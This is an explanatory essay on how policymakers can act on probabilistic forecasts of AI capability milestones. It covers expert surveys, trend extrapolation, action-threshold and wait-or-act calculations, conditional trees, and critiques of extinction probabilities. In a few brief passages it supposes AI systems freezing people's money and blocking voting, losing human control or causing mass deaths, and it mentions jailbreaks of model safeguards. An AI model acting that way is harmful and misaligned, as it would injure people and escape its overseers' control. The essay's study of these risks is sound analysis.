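# How policymakers act on probabilistic forecasts of AI capability milestones

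## What an AI milestone forecast says and what an official must decide

A capability milestone is something an AI system can do, such as finishing a day's programming work unaided, defined precisely enough that people can later agree whether it has happened. A probabilistic forecast gives the chance that a milestone will be reached by a certain date, or assigns probabilities to a range of dates. Research institutes, forecasting websites, independent modellers and AI companies all publish such forecasts, and some write them with governments in mind. Most attention goes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means an AI system that does most kinds of mental work at least as well as people do. The exact definition of AGI can move the forecast date by decades.

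The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a typical example. The Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, in which year. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

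The 2050 forecast is conditional because it assumes that agreement will come before 2100. An official who reads it as "even odds by 2050" therefore overstates the chance. Multiplying by the 0.8 probability of agreement before 2100 gives 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050, and 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, by 2039. The probability reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough, since the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Still, "about one chance in five by 2039" is much more useful than "2050" to a minister planning for the 2030s.

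The range from 2039 to 2065 also combines experts' own uncertainty with disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), LEAP's first report, found that each accounted for roughly half of the variation across all questions. A panel of people who are all unsure can produce the same median as a panel of confident people who contradict each other, but in the second case an adviser would want to find out why they disagree.

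A forecast's resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether the event has occurred. The Institute counts a commercially available system as AGI if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must do so at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that outperformed every virologist but was a mediocre lawyer would not count, nor would one that cost six times as much as human labour. A biosecurity official may care only about the virology, so the AGI date could come years too late for that official.

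Whether a forecast has come true can depend on the rule used to judge it, as a case from late November 2026 shows. Inc. Russia reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November that he had prepared with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. A week later, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed a series of independent technical checks, and the main ones succeeded, but the Clay Institute had not recognised the problem as solved. A year earlier, according to Murphy and colleagues, the median LEAP expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast has very likely come true under a rule that requires a machine-checked proof, but not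 yet under one that requires the prize to be awarded. Some forecasts have no rule at all. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027" and no definition, so there is no standard for grading the prediction.

Forecasts are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If the Riemann proof stands, an expert who said 60% by 2040 may still be perfectly calibrated. Checking calibration requires many forecasts that have come due. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy institute RAND, lists the lack of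 such forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Some short-range forecasts have come due, and *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that most of them predicted slower progress than occurred.

### Where the numbers come from

Forecasts also come from platforms, as well as from expert panels and superforecasters. The best-known platform, Metaculus, pools its users' predictions. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users when a system would be able to pass a set of tests. In October 2025 the pooled answer was June 2033, with a displayed range from October 2028 to June 2045. Users choose whether to take part, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, warns that they seem to be unusually interested in AI. A pooled date can also change just because different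 people answer, so *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* follows named individuals instead.

Forecasters can also extrapolate a trend without convening a panel. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. METR's older estimate was that the time horizon doubles every seven months, which *METR Time Horizons* converts to growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, puts the doubling time since 2024 at around three and a half months, or nearly elevenfold growth a year, and advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than its latest point.

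Even for a clearly defined milestone, extrapolation can give a date years earlier than an expert panel does. On 8 May 2026, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings, or five months at the fast rate and ten at the slow one. That gives a date between October 2026 and March 2027. The median LEAP expert, asked that same spring, gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. An official should not simply prefer the extrapolation, because it uses growth rates that METR estimated at 50% success and assumes that the trend will continue.

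Modellers also represent the causes of the trend. On 5 November 2026 METR published an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. Since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Five days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, revised its dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's report to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. They kept only the runs of their model that matched this pace, which gave a median of February 2027 for what they call a superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

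Less than three months before, the most aggressive of the group's forecasts had given a speed-up of that size by November a probability of under 4%. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February the *AI 2027* forecasters had moved AGI back to between 2029 and 2032 because progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace they expected. AGI and a superhuman researcher are different milestones, so their dates are not exactly comparable, but the forecasts changed direction within a year. Much of the reversal rests on one report whose evidence outsiders cannot fully check, because Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

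AI companies see that evidence first. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that policymakers outside the companies can hardly get a strong sense of how fast AI is progressing. The companies' dates therefore deserve attention. They also deserve some suspicion, because the companies are selling something and because a company's target is a statement of intent with no probability attached.

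AI systems now make forecasts too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes them as equal to the best humans on ordinary questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier.

The latest figures from these sources differ in milestone as much as in date:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Figure | When made | Reported by |
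|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 80% success on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more | Median 2030 | Spring 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Superforecasters | The same | Median 2028 | Spring 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Metaculus users | Passing a two-hour test in which judges try to tell the system from a person, among other tests | September 2032 | March 2026 | Longterm Wiki |
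| AI researchers | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 | 2023 | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI researchers | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 | 2023 | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | A company would sooner keep only its AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
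| AI Futures Project | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| OpenAI | An AI system that does AI research | Company target of March 2028 | Reported November 2026 | The Indian Express |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | AGI | 65% by 2028, up from 50% | November 2026 | Inc. Russia |

A single survey gave two dates 69 years apart, 2047 and 2116, partly because the later date is for full automation, which requires firms to deploy the machines as well as laboratories to build them. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages, capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and an official needs to know which one a date refers to. Sarma and colleagues also say that rewording a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

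Different definitions explain only part of the gap between forecasts. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone requires systems better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is in most respects a harder test than LEAP's AGI. But the Project gives it about even odds of being met before 2028, while LEAP's experts put AGI around mid-century. The LEAP panel answered six months before METR's report, and some of its members may have changed their forecasts since. The rest of the gap is disagreement about what will happen. Writing after METR's report, Zvi thought in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not.

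### Which decisions depend on the date

Officials seldom see forecasts in this detail. On 19 November 2026 the defence news site Defense One carried *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), with a headline saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. A headline like this gives the early end of someone's forecast range but not the probability.

The people who might act on a forecast have different powers. Legislators pass laws and approve spending. Ministers and their advisers set priorities, and civil servants draft the rules and run the programmes. Security officials plan for attacks and for rival states. Staff at government AI institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, test what models can do. For each of them, the useful number is the chance that a milestone arrives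 before a measure could take effect.

A legislature might consider a bill that would bind AI developers from 2029. The chance of AGI before then is well under 20% according to LEAP's figures, which would leave time to debate the bill. According to the AI Futures Project's figures, the law may well come too late, and only a measure that takes effect within months would help. Building evaluation capacity has a similar lead time, because an institute must hire staff and gain access to models before it can test them. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

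Timing matters differently for export rules, because a chip that a government keeps from a rival today affects the models the rival can train over the next few years. The rules are therefore worth most if the milestone falls inside that period. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported in late November that Nvidia had stopped sending AI chips to four South-East Asian countries after the United States tightened its restrictions. Emergency plans and safeguards often depend on a milestone much narrower than AGI. Zvi's *AI #196* noted the same month that the United States now has a national policy for nucleic acid screening, which means checking orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. The relevant milestone for the timing of that policy is AI's ability to help someone make a pathogen. Funding may depend least on dates. Sarma and colleagues recommend continuing to invest in innovation whatever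 one believes about timelines, and basing workforce policy on observed changes in the labour market.

An official cannot learn from any of these dates what effect their own choice would have. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given action would change that chance. Conditional forecasts help somewhat. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, summarises a survey in which economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public forecast economic growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Even under rapid progress, only the AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year. A finance ministry can use these forecasts without settling when rapid progress will come.

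But a conditional forecast does not necessarily show what a policy would cause. Forecasters might give a higher chance of AGI by 2030 if Congress passes a licensing law than if it does not, even if the law would not speed up AI, because Congress may be more likely to pass it when AI is already advancing fast. An official who wants to know what the law would do has to ask forecasters to hold the rest of the world fixed, which is a harder question. The AI Futures Project's forecast is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development, and governments could decide to slow it.

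All these figures show what forecasters expect, not how officials respond. Researchers study officials' responses partly through past decisions and partly through structured exercises. One such exercise is a serious game, in which people play roles and make decisions for study or training. Elicitation is a structured way of drawing out a person's beliefs, probabilities or preferences.

Opinion divides three ways on what officials should do. Some would estimate the probability of a milestone and act when it exceeds an action threshold, the probability above which the expected benefits of acting outweigh the harms. Lifland and colleagues reason similarly when they call for a pause, or at least a marked slowdown, based on their 2027 dates. Sceptics answer that laws and budgets should not rest on forecasts that have so little track record and can shift by years within a few months. Others would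 stop tying plans to a date at all. Zvi, for example, argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case 2027 passes without the milestone.

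## The case for acting on the probabilities

A government that gives its AI institute no new money this year is betting that the milestones it fears are far off or would do little harm, whether or not any minister has said so. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments identified the first superforecasters, wrote that "every consequential thing we do in the world is an implicit forecast" (quoted in Dardaman and Gupta, *Asking Better Questions*, 2023). In *One without the Other?*, Gleditsch makes the same argument about academic advice, since recommending a policy means predicting its consequences.

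If officials can't avoid forecasting, they can still choose whether to do it openly. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, points out in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people at congressional hearings on AI assume the risks are large enough to matter, but hardly any of them state the probability they start from. He compares this with inflation, where the Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected economists' expectations since the 1960s, so central bankers can see when beliefs shift and by how much. Karger wants a similar reference point for AI, which would let people who think the published figure is far too high or too low say why.

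A stated probability can also turn out to be badly calibrated, whereas "a serious possibility" can hardly be wrong. That is why Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, favour contests that demand numbers. The contests showed that some people are consistently more accurate than others, and that a weighted average of many forecasts can draw on the knowledge of a whole crowd. Nobody can average "unlikely" with "quite possible". (Whether officials read words and numbers differently is a question for experiments, which come later.)

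In the Forecasting Research Institute's recent study *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted the results of a randomised trial of how access to large language models affects people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters were more accurate than biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Seeing one another's forecasts as well made the range of their estimates much narrower. They also said that if a repeat of the trial found that AI improved performance fivefold, they would expect an outbreak to be twice as likely.

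AGI has never happened before, and some philosophers and economists, including Mill and Keynes, have doubted that a unique event has a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) answer that a probability can simply report how strongly someone believes something. Governments already act on such beliefs about unique events. No government could set policy towards Iran, for example, without some view of whether it would comply with the 2015 nuclear agreement. This argument shows that a probability for AGI is meaningful, but not that anyone's estimate is accurate.

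### How high a probability is high enough

Suppose that a government could protect its power grid against AI systems able to carry out a major cyberattack unaided. Let *p* be the chance that this milestone arrives while the protection would still matter, and *L* the loss to expect if it arrives and the grid is unprotected. The protection costs *C*, in the same units as *L*, and averts a share *e* of the loss. Without protection, the expected loss is *pL*. With protection, the government pays *C* for certain and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Acting is the better choice when

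*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *C*/(*eL*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. An official can work it out before consulting any forecaster, because it depends only on what the measure costs and what it would achieve.

In an invented example, protection costs 2 billion and would avert half of a 40 billion loss. The threshold for acting is then a probability of 2/(0.5 × 40), or 10%.

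| Chance of the milestone | Expected loss without acting | Cost of acting plus remaining expected loss | Gain from acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 10% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 20% | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 8 |

Disagreement about the probability matters to the decision only when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, which here is 10%. If one forecaster says 20% and another says 50%, policymakers should protect the grid whichever is right. Estimates of 5% and 20% are closer together, but only the higher one justifies protecting the grid.

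The same test applies to real forecasts. Suppose an official treats the AI Futures Project's estimate of 35–65% for automated white-collar work and LEAP's figure of well under 20% for AGI before 2029 as estimates of roughly the same thing. If a measure is worth taking only when the probability is above 25%, the official has to decide which forecast to believe. Neither forecast justifies a measure with a threshold of 70%, and both may justify a very cheap precaution.

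Other figures in the formula are often more worth arguing about than the probability. If the grid protection averted only a tenth of the loss instead of half, its threshold would rise from 10% to 50%. An official might therefore learn more from an engineer who knows how well the protection works than from another forecaster. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still disagree about what to do, because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. In the formula, they would assign different values to *C* and *L*.

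Policymakers can also use the formula to calculate how effective a measure must be at a given probability. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel drawn from 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. For a risk with a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion loss, a $1 billion measure pays for itself if it averts more than *C*/(*pL*), or 10%, of the loss. The experts thought that sensible regulation could reduce the worst risks without removing them, so the debate over such a measure would be about whether it averts more than 10% of the loss.

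This method assumes that someone is willing to measure deaths, lost freedoms and public spending on one scale. It also treats a sure loss of 2 as equal to a gamble that loses 2 on average, but a government that could not recover from the larger loss might reasonably act even when the probability is below the threshold. The method is least reliable where the potential losses are greatest. If the loss in the example were 4,000 instead of 40, the threshold would be 0.1%, and the decision could depend on whether the true chance was one in 500 or one in 5,000. Karger concedes that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events.

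### Acting now or waiting to learn more

The threshold compares acting now with never acting, but officials can usually wait and decide later. In the grid example, a 20% chance makes acting now worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 40 − 2, or 2 billion. Suppose that waiting a year will reveal the chance to be either 2% or 38%, with equal probability, so the average is still 20%. If it is 2%, the government leaves the grid alone and gains nothing. If it is 38%, and protection still averts half the loss, acting then yields 0.38 × 0.5 × 40 − 2, or 5.6 billion. Waiting is therefore worth half of 5.6 billion, or 2.8 billion, which is more than acting now because the government avoids spending 2 billion on protection if the chance is only 2%.

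But the delay may also weaken the measure, because engineers need time to install the equipment or because attackers strike before it is ready. If late protection averts only a quarter of the loss, acting at 38% is worth 1.8 and waiting is worth 0.9, so the government should act now. The two choices break even when late action averts just under 40% of the loss. How long a measure takes to work therefore matters as much as the probability. Even with the same forecast and very informative news over the year, waiting isn't worth it if it makes the measure more than about a fifth less effective.

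New evidence is also worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. If a year of evidence could move the probability only to 15% or 25%, the government would protect the grid either way, so it would gain nothing by waiting.

*Metis AI* (2026) summarises two classic economic results on whether to act or wait. Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to choose differently later is valuable. Dixit and Pindyck argued in 1994 that an irreversible commitment uses up that ability, so the threshold for making one should be higher. Both results favour waiting when the action can't be undone. But the harm from not acting can also be irreversible, as in a climate policy exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), where carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere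 for centuries. Waiting can be best there if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if they learn slowly and a tipping point may be close.

Some learning about AI comes from building it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a technology both by developing it and by letting time pass. Restraint now preserves the option of halting later if the technology proves too dangerous, but it forgoes what further development would have taught. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers when to schedule an extra period of safety research. Waiting for stronger AI systems may make the research more productive and gives its findings less time to go out of date, but it leaves the public less protected in the meantime. In the paper's model, delay is worthwhile only when stronger systems make the research more productive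 and findings from earlier research would have lost their value.

A government can also prepare now so that it has a better choice later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, compares full deployment, simply waiting, and a small pilot that teaches a firm how to use the technology before it commits. In the grid example, suppose the government spends 0.3 billion now on designs, contracts and trained staff so that late protection can still avert half the loss. Waiting is then worth 2.8 − 0.3, or 2.5 billion, compared with 2 billion for acting now and 0.9 billion for waiting without preparation. The paper also cites a warning that not every delay preserves an option. The decision-maker needs a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime and a real decision still to come. A minister who waits without legal powers, staff or a review date has none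 of these.

Waiting a year may reveal very little about the largest risks. Karger describes a project in which the Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but their views barely converged. They also forecast how the answers to questions about events before 2030 would change their minds. By those forecasts, even the best question would close only about one percentage point of the gap, on average. If a government waits for these two groups to agree before it acts, it will probably still not have acted by 2030.

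### Finding the questions that would change minds

Forecasters may learn faster if they ask better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such questions. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events in which each branch shows how the forecast of a final outcome would change if an event happened or didn't. The final outcome in this study was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000.

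The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They recruited the experts through their funders and their own networks, and did not seek a representative sample. Thirteen of the experts put the chance of extinction above 10%.

Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee first gave a probability for extinction by 2100, then brainstormed events that would raise it a lot and were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, usually 2030. The interviewee picked the best event and estimated the chance of extinction if it happened, then repeated the process for later dates such as 2050 and 2070. Interviewees knew they would win $1,000 if their interview led to one of the study's most valuable questions.

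The interviewees' ideas were too vague to forecast, so a team of question writers turned them into 75 questions with resolution criteria. One expert worry became a question about whether AI systems in some country would, by 2030, stop a substantial number of people from using their money, voting, moving freely, going online, or getting housing or work. The criteria included freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election.

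Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction, then spent about a minute estimating answers to each question. The researchers chose a shortlist using these estimates and rankings from five colleagues who knew the worried experts' views. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and 11 worried experts answered smaller selections. For each question, respondents estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

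The researchers scored each question by its value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. If *c* is the event and *U* is extinction,

value of information = P(*c*) × D[P(*U*|*c*), P(*U*)] + P(not *c*) × D[P(*U*|not *c*), P(*U*)].

Here P(*U*|*c*) is the chance of extinction if the event happens, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. The researchers divided the result by the highest score possible for that person, which a question would get only if its answer completely settled whether extinction would happen. One superforecaster, for example, thought the event in the question about money and voting had only a 0.5% chance of happening, but that if it did, the chance of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10%. If it didn't, the chance would fall to about 0.05%. The question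 scored 25% of that person's maximum, because a hundredfold change can matter even when it is unlikely.

For events due by 2030, the interview questions scored nine times as high on average as popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, a site where users trade on predictions. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (*p* = 0.025). For later events, they scored eleven times as high, but that result was not statistically significant. The comparison somewhat favors the interview questions, since the superforecasters who rated them had also helped to choose the shortlist. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that users of the websites aren't trying to write questions that predict extinction.

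The question about money and voting ranked first among the 2030 questions for both superforecasters and worried experts. However, one superforecaster's score of 25% accounted for most of that group's 3.55% average, and the other seven averaged only about half a percent. The groups disagreed more about AI capabilities. The question of whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040 scored 4.19% of the maximum among the experts, although only four of them answered, and 0.14% among the superforecasters. The superforecasters would learn more from actual harm, above all from an accident in which AI killed over a million people and governments failed to respond properly. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments which mainly track capabilities and investment may be relying on them too heavily as indicators of extinction risk. With so few respondents, this suggests tracking harms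 alongside capabilities rather than instead of them.

A high-scoring question may also be useless for a particular decision. The researchers measured changes in belief about extinction, but an official needs to know whether the answer could move the probability across an action threshold. For the government with a 10% threshold for protecting its grid, an answer that moved the forecast from 20% to 45% would change nothing, while a much smaller move from 12% to 8% would change the decision. Officials who wanted to use conditional trees would first have to name a decision and its threshold, and then ask the experts what could move the forecast across it.

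### Whether a policy would change the probability

Conditional trees alone don't resolve the objection from Sarma and colleagues that a 20% chance doesn't show whether acting would change that chance. McCaslin and colleagues neither required the links in their trees to be causal nor asked whether they were. If AI systems froze people's bank accounts, forecasters would think extinction more likely, partly because the freeze would reveal something about the systems and the people in charge of them. A government that banned AI from banking could prevent such a freeze without making extinction much less likely.

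Defenders of probabilities reply that forecasters should estimate the chance of the harm twice, once without the policy (*p*₀) and once with it (*p*₁). If the policy changes the chance of the harm but not its size, acting is worthwhile when *p*₀ − *p*₁ > *C*/*L*. The difference between the two forecasts then matters much more to the official than the level of either one.

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study, the median expert put the chance at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if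 AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% when the experts then assumed both that AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and that the law required companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

Together, the two measures cut the chance by 0.85 percentage points, or 68%, which is the *e* in the threshold formula. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the expected saving in 2028 is about 850 lives. This policy forecast applies only if AI reaches the influenza capability, so the official also needs a milestone forecast and has to multiply the saving by the probability it gives. If that probability were 20%, a figure invented for this example, the expected saving would be about 170 lives, which the official could weigh against the cost of screening and safer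 models.

The study also showed that a conditional forecast can remain useful even when the forecast date is wrong. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Officials who had relied on the date would have been years late, but the conditional forecast already gave a rough estimate of how much more worried the experts would be once a model passed the test.

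A pair of forecasts isolates a policy's effect only if the forecasters hold everything else fixed, as the study did with AI's influenza capability. It also helps if they explain their reasoning. Karger thinks policymakers find it harder to rely on a "black box number" from a group of strangers than on analysts who can describe the mechanisms behind a decision. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that future tournaments should reward people for finding early-warning signs and for writing explanations that help policymakers recognise them, as well as for accuracy.

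McCaslin and colleagues describe a possible process in which experts and skilled forecasters, after forecasting the risks, would predict which policies would reduce them most and what each would cost. The researchers would ask policymakers whether the answers were useful, then use the replies to write the next questions. But nobody yet knows how accurate people are at conditional forecasts, and forecasters in the conditional trees study often struggled to make theirs consistent. Some of their first answers implied that extinction together with some other event was more likely than extinction itself. Accuracy is harder to check for policies than for milestones, because a government that requires DNA screening will never find out what would have happened in 2028 without it.

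## The case against basing policy on these probabilities

An official can calculate a threshold exactly and still decide badly if the probability is only a guess. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this criticism of one kind of forecast, the probability that AI will cause human extinction. The two Princeton computer scientists reissued the essay in October 2026 because they thought the public and policymakers were paying more attention to such forecasts than ever.

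Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government has to explain why it restricts people, because they can't ignore a law the way they can ignore a stranger's odds on a horse race. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the government should not limit freedom because of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The restriction would harm the people and firms who benefit from those models. A minister who told them that AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction would have to say where the 10% came from, and could only repeat whatever explanation the forecaster had given.

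Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster could offer only three kinds of explanation for a probability, one of which is induction from past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

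A forecaster with no past cases might instead deduce a probability from a trusted model. Scientists do this for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to unobserved large ones, and by using data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no comparable physics. Some modellers estimate the computing power that AGI will need by assuming that it must do about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much shakier than the ones about asteroids, and it does not address loss of control.

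The remaining basis for these probabilities is the forecaster's own judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as an AI lowering global temperatures because computers run better in the cold.

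The format of the question can matter more than who answers it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) cites a 2023 survey by the Institute about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents gave a percentage. When they gave odds of "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

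### Can a good record replace an explanation?

People trust some forecasters who can't fully explain their judgements because those forecasters have often been right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record is not a good reason to trust forecasts of very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. The second forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, but this hardly affects the second forecaster's score, because such events almost never happen. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecasters answer different questions, each would need to make around 100 million forecasts before the better one was 95% likely to have the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, which measures squared error, each would need to make around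 a trillion.

These numbers are so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. On events with a true probability below 1%, the better forecaster's average advantage in logarithmic score is then about 0.0025 per event, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. A little over 1,000 such events, or about 100,000 questions of all kinds, would be enough to tell the two apart. An institute could conceivably collect that many, but an official would still have to assume that someone who is good at forecasting events such as bank failures is also good at forecasting extinction.

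The tournament doesn't support that assumption. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants' accuracy on those questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. An official therefore can't choose between 3% and 0.38% by asking which forecasters have been more accurate so far.

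Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about existential risk. Logarithmic scoring also encourages high estimates. The penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens is infinite, so an unsure forecaster does better to report the high end of their range. If the true chance of catastrophe is 0.01% and officials believe it is 1%, they overestimate the expected loss a hundredfold. With billions of lives at stake, that error could persuade them to halt AI development.

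Officials may also misread the probabilities they are given. While chairing the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousandth of hers.

A reader comments under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. The two recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks for policies that also do some good if it is high. People whom an AI disaster would harm could also ask a government that did nothing to justify the low probability it had assumed. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that taking away someone's freedom needs more justification than leaving it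 alone, but that is a claim about political morality and does not depend on how good the forecasts are.

Another commenter argues that AI has no obvious "no safety work" case to compare a policy with. This is a problem for defenders of probabilities who want one forecast with a policy and one without it. Scientists can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody intervenes, because its path doesn't depend on people. But AI companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building a product, so forecasters have to agree on what "no safety work" means before their two numbers mean anything.

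### Two numbers instead of one

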